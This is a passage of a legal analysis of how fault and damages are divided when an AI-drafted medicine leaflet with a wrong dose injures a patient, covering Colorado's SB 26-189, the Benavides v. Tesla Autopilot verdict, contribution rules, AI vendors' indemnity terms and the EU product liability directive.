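Colorado has passed an AI law that provides for dividing fault, but it doesn't cover the leaflet. SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14, 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers automated systems that influence "consequential decisions", such as whether a person gets a job, a home, a loan, insurance or health care. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the act sets out how to allocate fault between developers and deployers when someone sues for unlawful discrimination under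 existing law. The leaflet's publisher made no decision about the patient, who is suing over an overdose, not discrimination. The act also excludes some tools that people use solely to draft or summarize information for human review.

Suppose a bank uses a developer's model to score loan applicants, and the scores lead it to reject people because of their race. Section 6-1-1707 of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires a court to decide what share of the fault for the violation belongs to the bank and what share to the developer. The section creates no new joint and several liability, so it gives an applicant no new right to collect one party's share from the other. Any such right has to come from existing law, and in most injury cases there isn't one, because Colorado has generally limited each defendant's liability to its own percentage of fault since 1986.

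The section also protects the developer by making it liable only if the bank used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract, and the system materially influenced the decision. If the bank had used a tool meant for sorting customer emails to score loans, the bank alone would answer for that.

The section also voids any contract term, called an indemnity, that shifts one company's liability for its own conduct onto the other. This rule does not apply to a developer that made the disclosures the act requires and whose customer used the system in an unapproved way. Companies may still buy insurance.

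A legislature could extend these rules to edited drafts, and the result for the leaflet would depend heavily on the developer's marketing. If the developer had advertised its model for writing health information, the publisher's use would qualify, and the developer would owe its 30%. Terms of service that prohibited medical use probably wouldn't change that, because advertising a use is enough under the Colorado wording. But a developer that knew people used its chatbot for medical writing, and never promoted that use, might owe nothing, and the patient would then collect only the publisher's $100,000. Liability under ordinary negligence law depends on whether a use was foreseeable, which is a much wider category than the uses a company has approved.

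Without the ban on indemnities, the terms of service could require the publisher to repay whatever the developer had to pay an injured person. A wealthy publisher would then bear the whole loss instead of 70% of it. This publisher has only $100,000, so the developer would compete with the patient for that money. If the publisher went bankrupt and its creditors shared its money in proportion to their claims, the patient would get $70,000 on a $700,000 claim, and the developer would get the other $30,000 on a $300,000 claim.

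Some supporters of stronger AI regulation criticize the act. It replaced a 2024 Colorado law that would have required developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC objects that the legislature removed that duty, along with requirements for risk management programs and impact assessments, and that only the attorney general can enforce the act. The removed requirements matter for dividing fault because a court needs a standard of conduct to compare the parties against. A jury can more easily judge how far a developer fell short if a statute spells out what the developer should have done.

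Defenders can answer that the act leaves existing discrimination claims in place. It also requires developers to tell deployers about their systems' known limitations, and requires both to keep records for at least three years. Those records should help a court decide who was more at fault. The Colorado Senate approved the compromise 34 to 1 in its final vote.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A federal jury in Miami has already divided fault between a careless user and the maker of an automated system. The system was Tesla's Autopilot, which helped with steering and speed but relied on the driver to watch the road. One night in April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing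 beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

In its motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone, noting that he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and that he admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. The plaintiffs said that Autopilot was defective because drivers could switch it on where it was unsafe, it did too little to make them pay attention, and its automatic braking did not respond to hazards outside the lane. Their expert witness Missy Cummings later said on a Bloomberg podcast, which Tesla attached to its motion, that the car had detected the parked vehicle but neither warned McGee nor braked.

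In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. McGee wasn't a defendant because he had already settled, according to *Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial*, but Florida juries can assign fault to people who aren't defendants. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts Tesla owes each side, and Tesla's motion gives the totals before the split.

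| | Jury's total | Tesla owes |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $23.10 million (33%) |
| Compensation for Benavides Leon's death | $59 million | $19.47 million (33%) |
| All compensation | $129 million | $42.57 million (33%) |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million (100%) |
| Total | $329 million | $242.57 million |

McGee's 67% share of the compensation is $86.43 million, none of which Tesla owes. Unless McGee's settlement was very large, Angulo and the Benavides family will never receive most of that money, just as the leaflet patient will never receive most of the publisher's $700,000.

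Punitive damages exist to punish a defendant, so the jury didn't divide them. They make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla was ordered to pay, and several liability does little to protect a company from an award like that. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That doesn't seem to follow, because a driver can deserve most of the blame for a crash while the carmaker's conduct is still bad enough to punish. Whether Tesla's conduct was that bad is a separate dispute, and Tesla says it met or exceeded every industry standard.

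Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have backed the company. They want the court to throw out the verdict or at least apply Florida's cap on punitive damages, which is three times the compensatory damages. The cap would reduce the current punitive award to $127.71 million and Tesla's total to $170.28 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), whose latest entry is dated July 9, lists the appeal as pending.

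Business groups object to the 33% as well as the $200 million. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for offering one safety feature without adding others that no carmaker had to include. The Chamber predicts that manufacturers will drop such features rather than risk unpredictable awards. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, replies that McGee thought he could use his phone because Tesla's marketing had led him to trust Autopilot too much.

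The same dispute would arise over the leaflet, with the developer citing the publisher's failure to check and the patient citing any advertisement that encouraged publishers to trust the draft. The Miami jury accepted that a user can be mostly to blame without being solely to blame, but its 33% figure doesn't apply to the leaflet. McGee was speeding in the dark with his eyes off the road, which is more reckless than failing to look up a dose, but the publisher had as long as it liked to check.

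### The unpaid $600,000

In the leaflet case, the developer pays $300,000 and the publisher pays $100,000, which is all it has. The patient collects $400,000, four times the amount available if the publisher's act ended the developer's liability, but still bears most of the loss.

| | Fault share | Loss borne |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30% | $300,000 |
| Publisher | 70% | $100,000 |
| Patient | 0% | $600,000 |

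The main objection is that the patient bears the 60% of the loss that the publisher cannot pay. The rule is meant to make people pay in proportion to their fault, and the patient is the only one without any fault. The patient had no way to find out whether the publisher was insured, but the developer chose to do business with the publisher and could have asked.

Critics also question whether the missing $600,000 is only someone else's debt. If the developer's model had given the right dose, the patient would have avoided the whole loss, not just 30% of it. The 30% is a measure of the developer's fault relative to the publisher's, and it is not obvious why that comparison should limit what the developer owes the patient.

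Supporters of several liability reply that the developer didn't cause the publisher's inability to pay. Suppose the publisher had written the leaflet without any AI and made the same mistake. The patient would collect $100,000, and nobody would expect a software company to supply the rest. When a careless developer is also involved, the patient also collects the developer's $300,000 share. These supporters conclude that the patient isn't entitled to a publisher that can pay in full, and that the developer's wealth is a poor reason to make it cover what the publisher can't.

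That reply is strong when the defendant has 1% of the fault, as Disney did, but weaker when a developer has 30%. In the version without AI, the patient bears the loss because there is no other wrongdoer to pay it. In the leaflet case there is one, so the court has to decide whether a careless company or an innocent patient bears the loss. Reallocation, which divides an uncollectible share among the remaining parties at fault, is one attempt at a compromise.

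Several liability also gives the lawyers odd incentives. Because the publisher can never pay more than $100,000, every percentage point of fault that moves from the publisher to the developer is worth $10,000 to the patient. An equal split would raise the patient's total from $400,000 to $600,000. The patient's lawyer therefore has reason to play down the publisher's fault, although the publisher may have behaved worse, while the developer's lawyer has reason to emphasize it. A business could exploit the rule by giving the job of final editor to a company with almost no assets, which would then bear most of the fault and owe most of the damages but be unable to pay them.

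Compulsory insurance would remove much of the problem. If the publisher had to carry $700,000 in liability insurance before it could publish dosing instructions, the patient would collect the full $1,000,000 and the developer would still pay only its own share. Most American states require drivers to carry such insurance. Extending that requirement to editors would be harder, because states have records of who owns cars but no list of people who publish edited AI drafts.

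## The view that the injured person may collect in full from either party

Under joint and several liability, the developer and the publisher are each liable for the full $1,000,000, and the patient may collect from either or both until that sum is paid. In the leaflet case, the patient collects the publisher's $100,000 and gets the other $900,000 from the developer. The developer's own share is still 30%, so it has overpaid by $600,000 and can demand that sum from the publisher through a claim for contribution. The claim is worthless here because the publisher has nothing left. The developer therefore bears the $600,000 loss that would fall on the patient under several liability.

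### One injury with two necessary causes

The case for this rule starts with the fact that the patient's overdose is an indivisible injury, meaning that nobody can say which part of it the developer caused and which part the publisher caused. Each party's carelessness was a but-for cause of the whole overdose, and a careless party in that position normally owes the whole loss. The publisher alone would pay for a separate injury that only it caused, such as a rash from the leaflet's ink.

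Changing one fact makes this argument stronger. Suppose the publisher did look up the dose, but in an official reference book that contained the same error. The publisher would not have been careless, and the developer, as the only wrongdoer, would owe the patient $1,000,000. Under several liability, the developer owes only $300,000 if the publisher was careless. The developer's conduct and the patient's injury are the same in both cases. It is hard to explain why the publisher's carelessness should reduce the patient's claim against the developer by $700,000, especially when the publisher cannot pay.

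On this view, the percentages determine how the two companies divide the loss between themselves. If one company can't pay its share, the other should pay it, since it helped cause the injury and the patient did not. A developer can also spread such losses across many customers, which a patient cannot do. This last argument is weaker for a free chatbot, whose developer has no price to raise and knows very little about most of the people using it.

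### How contribution works

The rule used to be much harsher on whoever paid. In *Merryweather v Nixan* (1799), a man who had paid the full £840 for damage that he and another man had done to a mill asked the other man for half. He got nothing, because the English court would not enforce contribution between wrongdoers. English and American law have mostly abandoned that position, which makes joint and several liability much easier to defend.

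Contribution is easiest to follow when both parties can pay. Give the publisher $5 million, and let the patient sue only the developer:

1. The patient proves the claim, and the court orders the developer to pay $1,000,000.
2. The developer pays, then claims against the publisher, in the same lawsuit or a later one.
3. The developer shows that the publisher was also liable to the patient for the same injury.
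4. The court sets the shares at 30/70 and orders the publisher to pay the developer $700,000.

Each company ends up paying its own share, just as it would under several liability, but the developer has had to pursue the publisher for repayment. With the original publisher, the order at the last step would still be for $700,000, but the developer would collect only $100,000.

English law generally applies joint and several liability to an indivisible injury. Under the *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978*, anyone liable for damage may recover contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage, even if one is liable in tort and the other for breach of contract. The court awards whatever is "just and equitable" given the responsibility of the person asked to contribute, from nothing to a complete indemnity, meaning repayment of the whole sum. In a case that Litigation Letter's *Assessing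 contribution* summarizes, the Court of Appeal held that judges should give most weight to each party's responsibility for the damage and only a limited role to conduct that did not cause it. For example, if the developer had hidden its test records after the injury, that should not change its share much.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects the Act to matter for AI. *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of a hospital trust that buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. Some duties are "non-delegable", meaning that the party owing them stays liable when it hands the work to someone else. A trust with such a duty could not avoid liability to an injured patient by blaming the developer for the defect. It would have to compensate the patient and then seek contribution from the developer.

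An editor can recover a contribution only from someone whom the injured person could have sued successfully. The taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model will often owe no duty of care for unforeseeable uses. If the developer owed the patient no such duty, a publisher that paid the patient $1,000,000 would recover nothing from the developer. And if the patient had already sued the developer in the United Kingdom and lost, the publisher could not reopen the points that the court had decided in the developer's favor.

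### When one party settles

Most injury claims settle, so the settlement rules can matter more than the trial rules. Suppose the developer settles with the patient in England for $800,000. Under the 1978 Act, the developer can seek contribution from the publisher without proving that it was itself careless, as long as the settlement was genuine and the patient's allegations, if true, would have made the developer liable. But it must prove that the publisher was liable. The Court of Appeal confirmed this when a firm of solicitors settled a client's claim and sought contribution from a barrister, as Travers Smith's *Percy v Merriman White and Mayall* explains.

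In England, a party that settles can still face a contribution claim. If the publisher pays the patient to drop the case, the developer can still pursue the publisher later. Many American states protect a party that settles in good faith from such claims, because few defendants would settle otherwise. These states differ in how they calculate how much the settlement reduces the other party's debt.

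If the publisher settles for the $100,000 it has, the developer still owes $900,000 in a state that deducts the dollars paid, and the patient recovers in full. In a state that deducts the settling party's share of fault, the developer owes only $300,000, so the patient ends up with $400,000, the same as under several liability. A patient's lawyer in the second state should be very reluctant to settle with a poor publisher. Deducting dollars, however, could let a patient release a rich publisher for $100,000 and collect $900,000 from the developer, which would have no claim against anyone. The requirement of good faith is supposed to prevent this, but judges have to decide how small a settlement can be before it looks suspicious.

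### Thresholds and reallocation

Many American states have kept joint and several liability only for defendants with a large share of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists 50% and 51% as the most common cut-offs, though Pennsylvania's is 60%. In one Pennsylvania case, *Spencer v. Johnson*, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares because an employer answers for its employee's fault. The total of 64% was above the cut-off, so the employer was liable for the full damages.

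A threshold does not help the leaflet patient. The publisher, with 70% of the fault, is liable for the full $1,000,000 but cannot pay it, and the developer, with 30%, owes only its own $300,000. Thresholds also make large sums depend on finer measurements of fault than juries can make. Under a 51% rule, a developer with 50% of the fault would pay $500,000, while one with 51% would pay $900,000.

Reallocation is a milder compromise. The court first divides the damages by fault, and if one party can't pay, it divides the missing amount among the others in proportion to their fault. Nguyen and colleagues cite a California case, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which two solvent wrongdoers had 10% and 40% of the fault and a third could not pay. The court left out the third and raised the other two shares to 20% and 80%. Connecticut, Illinois and Oregon have statutes that reallocate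 in proportion to fault.

The patient may have to absorb part of the missing amount, but only if the patient was at fault. In a variation of the leaflet case, the patient ignored a warning on the packet, and the jury assigned 30% of the fault to the developer, 60% to the publisher and 10% to the patient. The patient can now claim at most $900,000. The publisher owes $600,000 but pays only $100,000, which leaves $500,000 missing. The developer has three times as much fault as the patient, so under reallocation the developer absorbs $375,000 of that and the patient absorbs $125,000.

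| Rule | Developer pays | Publisher pays | Patient recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $300,000 | $100,000 | $400,000 |
| Proportional reallocation | $675,000 | $100,000 | $775,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $800,000 | $100,000 | $900,000 |

Under joint and several liability, this patient bears none of the publisher's unpaid share, although the patient was one of three careless parties. Reallocation seems fairer here because it treats the patient and the developer alike. In the original leaflet case, the two rules give the same result. The patient there was not at fault, so the developer would cover the entire shortfall and pay $900,000.

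### Failing to guard against a deliberate wrong

Dividing damages by share of fault works badly when one party's job was to protect people from the other. If a hotel leaves a broken lock on a guest's door and an intruder gets in and attacks the guest, a jury might well assign 95% of the fault to the attacker and 5% to the hotel. Under several liability, the hotel would owe only 5% of the damages, even though the lock was meant to keep intruders out, and it would owe less the worse the attacker behaved. The guest would have to collect the rest from the attacker, and most attackers have no money.

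Under Section 14 of the American Law Institute's volume on apportioning liability, a party that is liable because it failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong owes the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as its own. The Institute meant this rule to apply even in states that otherwise use several liability. In the example, the hotel would owe 100% of the damages and could seek contribution from the attacker.

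The rule does not apply to the leaflet's publisher, which was careless but did not mean to hurt anyone. It also does not make the developer pay when a poisoner changes the dose in an accurate draft, because section 14 applies only after a court has found that the developer had a duty to guard against the poisoning and failed to do so. A closer case would be a company that runs a leaflet-writing service for hospitals and learns that somebody is using a stolen account to alter doses. If the company did nothing for a week and a patient took one of those doses, a court could hold it liable for the poisoner's share too.

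### Repeating a false statement

Defamation law, which covers false statements that damage someone's reputation, has long allowed claims against both the first speaker and anyone who repeats the statement. Under the republication rule, a person who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if it were their own, and only quoting someone else is generally no defense. The first speaker may also have to pay for foreseeable harm caused by the repetition. In *McManus v Beckham* (2002), the owners of a memorabilia shop alleged that Victoria Beckham had told customers that an autograph on sale there was a fake. The English Court of Appeal allowed the owners to seek damages for the harm done by newspaper reports of the incident as well as by the original remark.

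Suppose our publisher puts out a newsletter about local doctors instead of a leaflet. The AI's draft includes an invented fraud conviction for one of them, and the publisher edits the prose and prints it. The publisher has repeated the accusation and can't avoid liability by blaming the model. The claim against the developer is harder, because the doctor would have to show that the developer counts as a publisher of the words at all and, in the United States, that it was also at least careless. If the doctor could show both, it would be easy to argue that the repetition was foreseeable, because people usually ask for a draft article in order to publish it.

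The English taskforce has not ruled out such a claim. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, it thinks a company that only licensed its model could count as a publisher if it had enough practical ability to prevent further publication. A developer has some of that ability while a statement keeps appearing in its own chatbot, but almost none once an editor has copied the text into a newsletter.

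Responsibility also depends on what the edit changed. If the draft said that the doctor "was investigated for fraud and cleared", and the publisher cut "and cleared" to save space, the publisher created the defamatory meaning and should answer for it alone.

Some people would instead protect the person who repeats the statement. Pearson, in *Whodunit?*, imagines an elderly blogger who posts an AI's false story about someone without realizing that it might be made up, and is sued when the post goes viral. He proposes a "negligence shield", under which people who use AI would be liable for harm they cause intentionally or recklessly, but not carelessly. The shield is appealing for the blogger but much less so for a commercial publisher of dosing instructions, which would owe the patient nothing for a careless error if the shield covered businesses.

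### How contracts move the loss

The patient signed no contract, so no agreement between the developer and the publisher can reduce what the patient may collect from either. But the developer and the publisher can agree on who bears the loss afterwards. The 1978 Act leaves these agreements in place, including terms that exclude contribution altogether. Colorado is unusual in banning certain indemnities in discrimination cases.

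AI companies promise to protect their business customers from some lawsuits. The promises in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Microsoft's product terms cover intellectual property claims, such as a complaint that the output copies someone's photograph. Google Cloud describes its promise the same way. None of these promises would cover harm from an overdose. Even in copyright cases, editing the output can end the protection, and the companies' terms differ on when that happens. The Google wording below comes from an undated clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*.

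| Company | Effect of an edit on the customer's protection |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | No protection where the customer modified or transformed the output |
| Google | Protection covers only "unmodified" output |
| Anthropic | No protection to the extent that the claim arises from the customer's edit |
| Microsoft | No protection if the customer knew, or should have known, that the edited output was likely to infringe |

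OpenAI's exclusion, read literally, would apply to a customer who corrected a comma. The same customer would keep the protection from Anthropic and Microsoft, because the comma had nothing to do with the copying. Microsoft's present wording also protects editors more than its original 2023 announcement of the commitment, which did not cover modifications of the output. Since most people edit drafts before using them, the stricter exclusions could remove the protection from a large part of ordinary use. These contract terms have roughly the same effect as the doctrine of superseding cause would have in court.

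When someone is hurt, the customer may have to cover the developer's losses. Microsoft's terms define a "High-Risk Use" as one in which an error or other failure of the service could cause death or serious injury, which probably describes a leaflet with dosing instructions. For such a use, the customer must cover Microsoft's damages and legal fees, even if the injured person claims that Microsoft was negligent. A 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement requires business customers to cover claims related to "Customer Content", which the company's earlier *Business Terms* define as both the input and the output. That seems to include a wrong dose in a draft. But the clause does not mention OpenAI's own negligence, and many American courts require clear wording before they make one party pay for another's negligence.

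Anthropic's customers take on less, since they must cover only claims about their inputs and about uses that break the company's rules. A claim over an ordinary leaflet might fall into neither group. Customers also agree not to rely on factual statements in the output without checking them, which would help Anthropic argue for a low share of the fault. Apart from the indemnities, the terms limit what either party can owe the other to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose a publisher had paid the patient $1,000,000 and was entitled to $300,000 in contribution from Anthropic. If the limit applied to that claim and the publisher had spent $2,000 on the model in those 12 months, it would recover only $2,000. Laws against unfair contract terms might prevent this, particularly where someone has been injured.

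These clauses are worth most to developers when the customer can pay. An indemnity like Microsoft's would raise the developer's claim against the original publisher from $600,000 to $900,000, but the developer would still collect nothing.

### A proposal for generative AI

Nguyen and colleagues want American legislatures to bring back joint and several liability for a narrow class of cases, in which two or more parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and unintentionally cause an indivisible injury. They use "deployer" for the company that provides the AI system, so the proposal would cover a developer that offers its own chatbot. It would less clearly cover a developer whose model another company had built into a leaflet-writing service. They expect those two companies to divide the risk by contract.

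Nguyen and colleagues base the proposal partly on an experiment in which many mock jurors blamed the AI itself, then shifted some of that blame to the user or the victim when they learned that an AI cannot bear legal fault. A user usually has less money than the company behind the AI, so a victim may never collect the share of damages that shifts to the user. Making the deployer liable for the full damages would solve this problem, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it would not help when jurors shift blame to the victim.

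The remedy is much larger than the problem they found, however. If jurors had wrongly moved ten percentage points from the developer to the publisher, the leaflet patient would lose $100,000 under several liability. Joint and several liability gives the patient $600,000 more than several liability. Most of that difference can be justified only by the older argument that a wrongdoer, not the patient, should bear the loss from the publisher's insolvency.

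Nguyen and colleagues also point to existing exceptions. Nevada and Oregon generally use several liability for negligence but keep joint and several liability for some kinds of pollution, and the EU's new product liability directive makes businesses that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. The pollution laws show that a legislature can make an exception for one kind of harm without giving up several liability elsewhere. They are a less convincing model for the leaflet, because it can be very hard to work out who did what when several factories pollute a river, whereas comparing the AI draft with the final leaflet shows fairly clearly what the developer's model wrote and what the publisher changed.

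The proposal could be expensive for small AI companies, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that it might slow them down. They think stronger incentives to invest in safety and insurance would justify this, but they do not estimate the size of the burden or the benefit. The rule would also do little for a patient if the developer was as poor as the publisher.

### When a party slightly at fault pays nearly everything

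Critics object most to cases like the one against Disney, in which a defendant with 1% of the fault had to pay 86% of the damages. In a more extreme example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim with 1% of the fault for a $100,000 injury can collect the other $99,000 from a defendant who also has 1%, even though a second, poorer defendant has 98%.

Defenders can answer that a party with a small share of the fault may still have done a serious wrong. The leaflet's developer has 30% of the fault if the publisher forgot to check the dose, but might have 5% if the publisher noticed the mistake and printed it anyway. The developer tested its model just as badly in both cases, and its share fell only because the publisher behaved worse. The rule also requires a party to pay only after a court has found that it was careless and that its carelessness caused the injury.

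That is a good answer to the claim that a 1% defendant is practically innocent, but lawyers still have an incentive to look for one. Under joint and several liability, the first percentage point of fault that a jury assigns to the developer is worth $900,000 to the leaflet patient, and further points add nothing. Under several liability, that first point is worth $10,000. If the publisher were penniless and the developer rich, a lawyer with a very weak case against the developer would still have good reason to sue it and hope that the jury assigned it a token share. The developer might pay a large settlement to avoid that risk, even over a draft it could have defended.

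A minimum share of fault would protect defendants who bear only a token share. Oregon, for instance, does not reallocate a share the injured person cannot collect to a defendant with 25% of the fault or less. Under that rule, the leaflet's developer, at 30%, would still pay $900,000, while a company in Disney's position would pay only its 1%. But the threshold would create another abrupt jump in liability. A developer with 25% of the fault for the leaflet would pay $250,000, and one with 26% would pay $900,000.

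## The view that developers should pay without proof of fault

Joint and several liability can get the leaflet patient the full $1,000,000, but the patient must first prove that the developer was careless. Supporters of strict liability would drop that requirement. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, compares strict liability with the rule on dangerous animals. In many places, a tiger's owner must pay anyone the tiger hurts, even if the owner took precautions.

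This rule helps the patient most when the developer was careful or when nobody can prove it was careless. The table shows how much the patient collects if the model's error helped cause the injury and the developer can pay.

| Who was careless | Several liability | Joint and several liability | Strict liability for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Publisher only | $100,000 | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
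| Neither | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |

### The case for strict liability

A famous American argument for strict liability comes from *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944). A bottle had exploded in the hand of Gladys Escola, a California waitress, who could not show what the bottler had done wrong. Most of the judges allowed the jury to infer carelessness from the explosion. Justice Roger Traynor would have made the company pay without any finding of carelessness, partly because an injured person cannot know the manufacturing process as well as the manufacturer does. American courts began to adopt strict liability for defective products in the 1960s.

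The leaflet patient knows even less than Escola did. The developer chose the training data, ran any tests and keeps the records of users' complaints, while the patient has seen only one leaflet. An expert witness could help, but Ramakrishnan, who mostly defends negligence law, admits that good ones may be hard to find. Many outside experts used to work at AI companies and may still own shares in them, and independent testers depend on those companies for access to the models. A careless developer could therefore win because the patient couldn't prove the carelessness.

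Supporters also argue that the developer can spread the loss. Suppose one job in 10,000 still injures a patient when the developer and publisher both take care, and the injury causes a $1,000,000 loss. The developer can add $100 to the price of each job or buy insurance, so that its customers pay for the injuries that come with the service they use, instead of one patient bearing the whole loss.

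Another argument is fairness. The developer earns money from every job, including the ones that go wrong. If it keeps that money while the patient bears the injury, the patient is in effect subsidizing the product. When the publisher checked the dose properly, this argument is stronger against the developer than against the publisher, because the model still made the mistake.

### The EU's product liability directive

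The EU adopted strict liability for defective products in 1985. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which national governments must write into their own law, replaces the 1985 law for products first supplied in the EU after December 8, 2026. A model released before that date stays under the 1985 rules, though a substantial update may turn it into a new product.

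Article 4 lists software as a product. The directive's recitals, which help courts interpret the articles, appear in a September 2024 text of the same law, the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). Recital 13 clarifies that software counts as a product even if it runs on the supplier's servers, and that AI providers count as manufacturers. A chatbot that is free to use is covered if a company supplies it as part of its business, but free and open-source software shared outside commercial activity is not.

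Article 6 lets a person claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for work. The patient's overdose clearly qualifies. A doctor falsely accused of fraud in an AI-drafted newsletter could not claim under the directive for damage to their reputation, and an airline passenger could not claim for money lost because of a chatbot's bad advice.

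The patient has to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between them. Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Under Recital 31, a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe, and manufacturers must allow for some foreseeable misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A publisher that trusts a plausible-looking dose is rather like that operator. The recital therefore weakens an argument developers could make, that nobody is entitled to expect a correct dose because everyone knows chatbots make mistakes.

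Article 10 then makes proof easier. A court presumes facts in the patient's favor in several situations, although the developer can try to disprove them:

- **The defect.** The court presumes one if the developer fails to hand over relevant evidence that it has to disclose, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
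- **The causal link.** The court presumes one if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from that defect.
- **Either or both.** The court presumes whatever is excessively difficult to prove, for example because of technical complexity, as long as the patient shows that it is likely.

The example of an obvious malfunction in Recital 46 is an exploding glass bottle. A wrong dose is less obvious because it looks like a right one until someone checks. But once the patient's lawyer compares the AI draft with the official product information, nobody can seriously dispute the error. The patient also doesn't have to explain how the model works.

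Under Article 11(1)(c), the developer escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably arose after it released the product. This defense fails if the defect came from a software update within the developer's control, so a developer that introduced the weekly/daily confusion in a later update could not use it. Another defense covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge available at the time, but a few test questions about weekly medicines would probably have revealed the confusion. Governments may withdraw this second defense for particular types of product.

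### Whether a wrong dose is a defect or only information

The developer's best argument rests on recital 13, under which information is not a product, so the directive does not cover the content of digital files, including the text of an e-book. If the publisher had copied the wrong dose from an e-book, the patient could not have used the directive to sue the e-book's publisher. A developer would argue that its model likewise only supplied words.

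The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case under the 1985 law. In *Krone* (2021), an Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, because the advice was a service rather than part of the paper. That reasoning probably protects the leaflet's publisher from strict liability, so the patient would have to sue it for negligence under national law.

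It is less clear that *Krone* protects the developer. In that case, the advice was printed in a newspaper, and the paper itself had no defect. A model is software, which the directive expressly covers. Recital 13 notes that software can cause damage "through its execution", and the model produced the wrong dose by running. On this reading, the defect is the model's tendency to confuse weekly and daily doses, and the AI draft is evidence of it. The directive also accepts that bad data can make a product unsafe, since recital 17 treats live traffic data as a component of a navigation system.

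The developer can reply that this reading would nearly abolish the exception for information, because everything a chatbot writes comes from running software. A publisher could then be strictly liable for a sentence if a program wrote it, but not if a journalist wrote the same sentence. The law often treats a machine's failure differently from a person's, so this result seems less strange than it sounds, but a court might want clearer instruction from lawmakers before adopting this reading.

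American courts face the same difficulty. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was a mother's lawsuit over a chatbot her son had used before his suicide. A federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims insofar as they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. As Ramakrishnan notes, the companies agreed to settle, so the case won't produce an appeal decision on how to apply that distinction.

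In Europe, the patient would have a better chance of compensation if the publisher had used a program designed to write medicine leaflets, because the public can expect such a program to get doses right. The outcome is hard to predict if the publisher used a general-purpose chatbot.

### Whether editing a draft modifies the product

Article 8(2) treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, as the manufacturer of the modified version. The publisher in the leaflet case does not become a manufacturer under this rule, because the product is the model and the publisher changed only the model's output. The developer therefore can't use the publisher's edits to argue that someone else is now the manufacturer.

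Changing the model itself, by contrast, can make a firm liable as a manufacturer. Suppose a software firm retrains the developer's model on old leaflets and sells the result as a leaflet-writing service. The firm may be liable if the retraining is a substantial modification. If safety law sets no threshold of its own, Article 4 makes a modification substantial when it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the developer's risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or raises the risk. However, Article 8(2) applies only to modifications made outside the developer's control, and a developer that authorized the retraining keeps control for this purpose. Many developers sell retraining as a feature, which would make it hard for them to shift liability to the firms that retrain their models.

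Article 11(1)(g) protects a modifier who proves that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. This works well for a firm that puts new brakes on a bicycle whose frame later snaps, but badly for one that retrains a neural network, because retraining can change behavior far beyond the subject of the new training data. The firm that retrained the model would need to show that the original made the same dosing error, which it can do only if it still has access to the original.

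If an AI drafts a design, editing its output can still modify a product, because the directive treats digital manufacturing files, such as instructions for a 3D printer, as products. Suppose a model drafts the file for a wheelchair bracket, and a firm makes the bracket thinner and sells the file. If the developer supplied the original file commercially, the firm has modified a product and may be liable as its manufacturer. If the bracket breaks at a joint the firm didn't change, Article 11(1)(g) may excuse the firm and leave the developer liable. But if the firm sells the file under its own name, it would count as the manufacturer even without the edit, and may lose that defence.

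### How the publisher's fault affects the developer's debt

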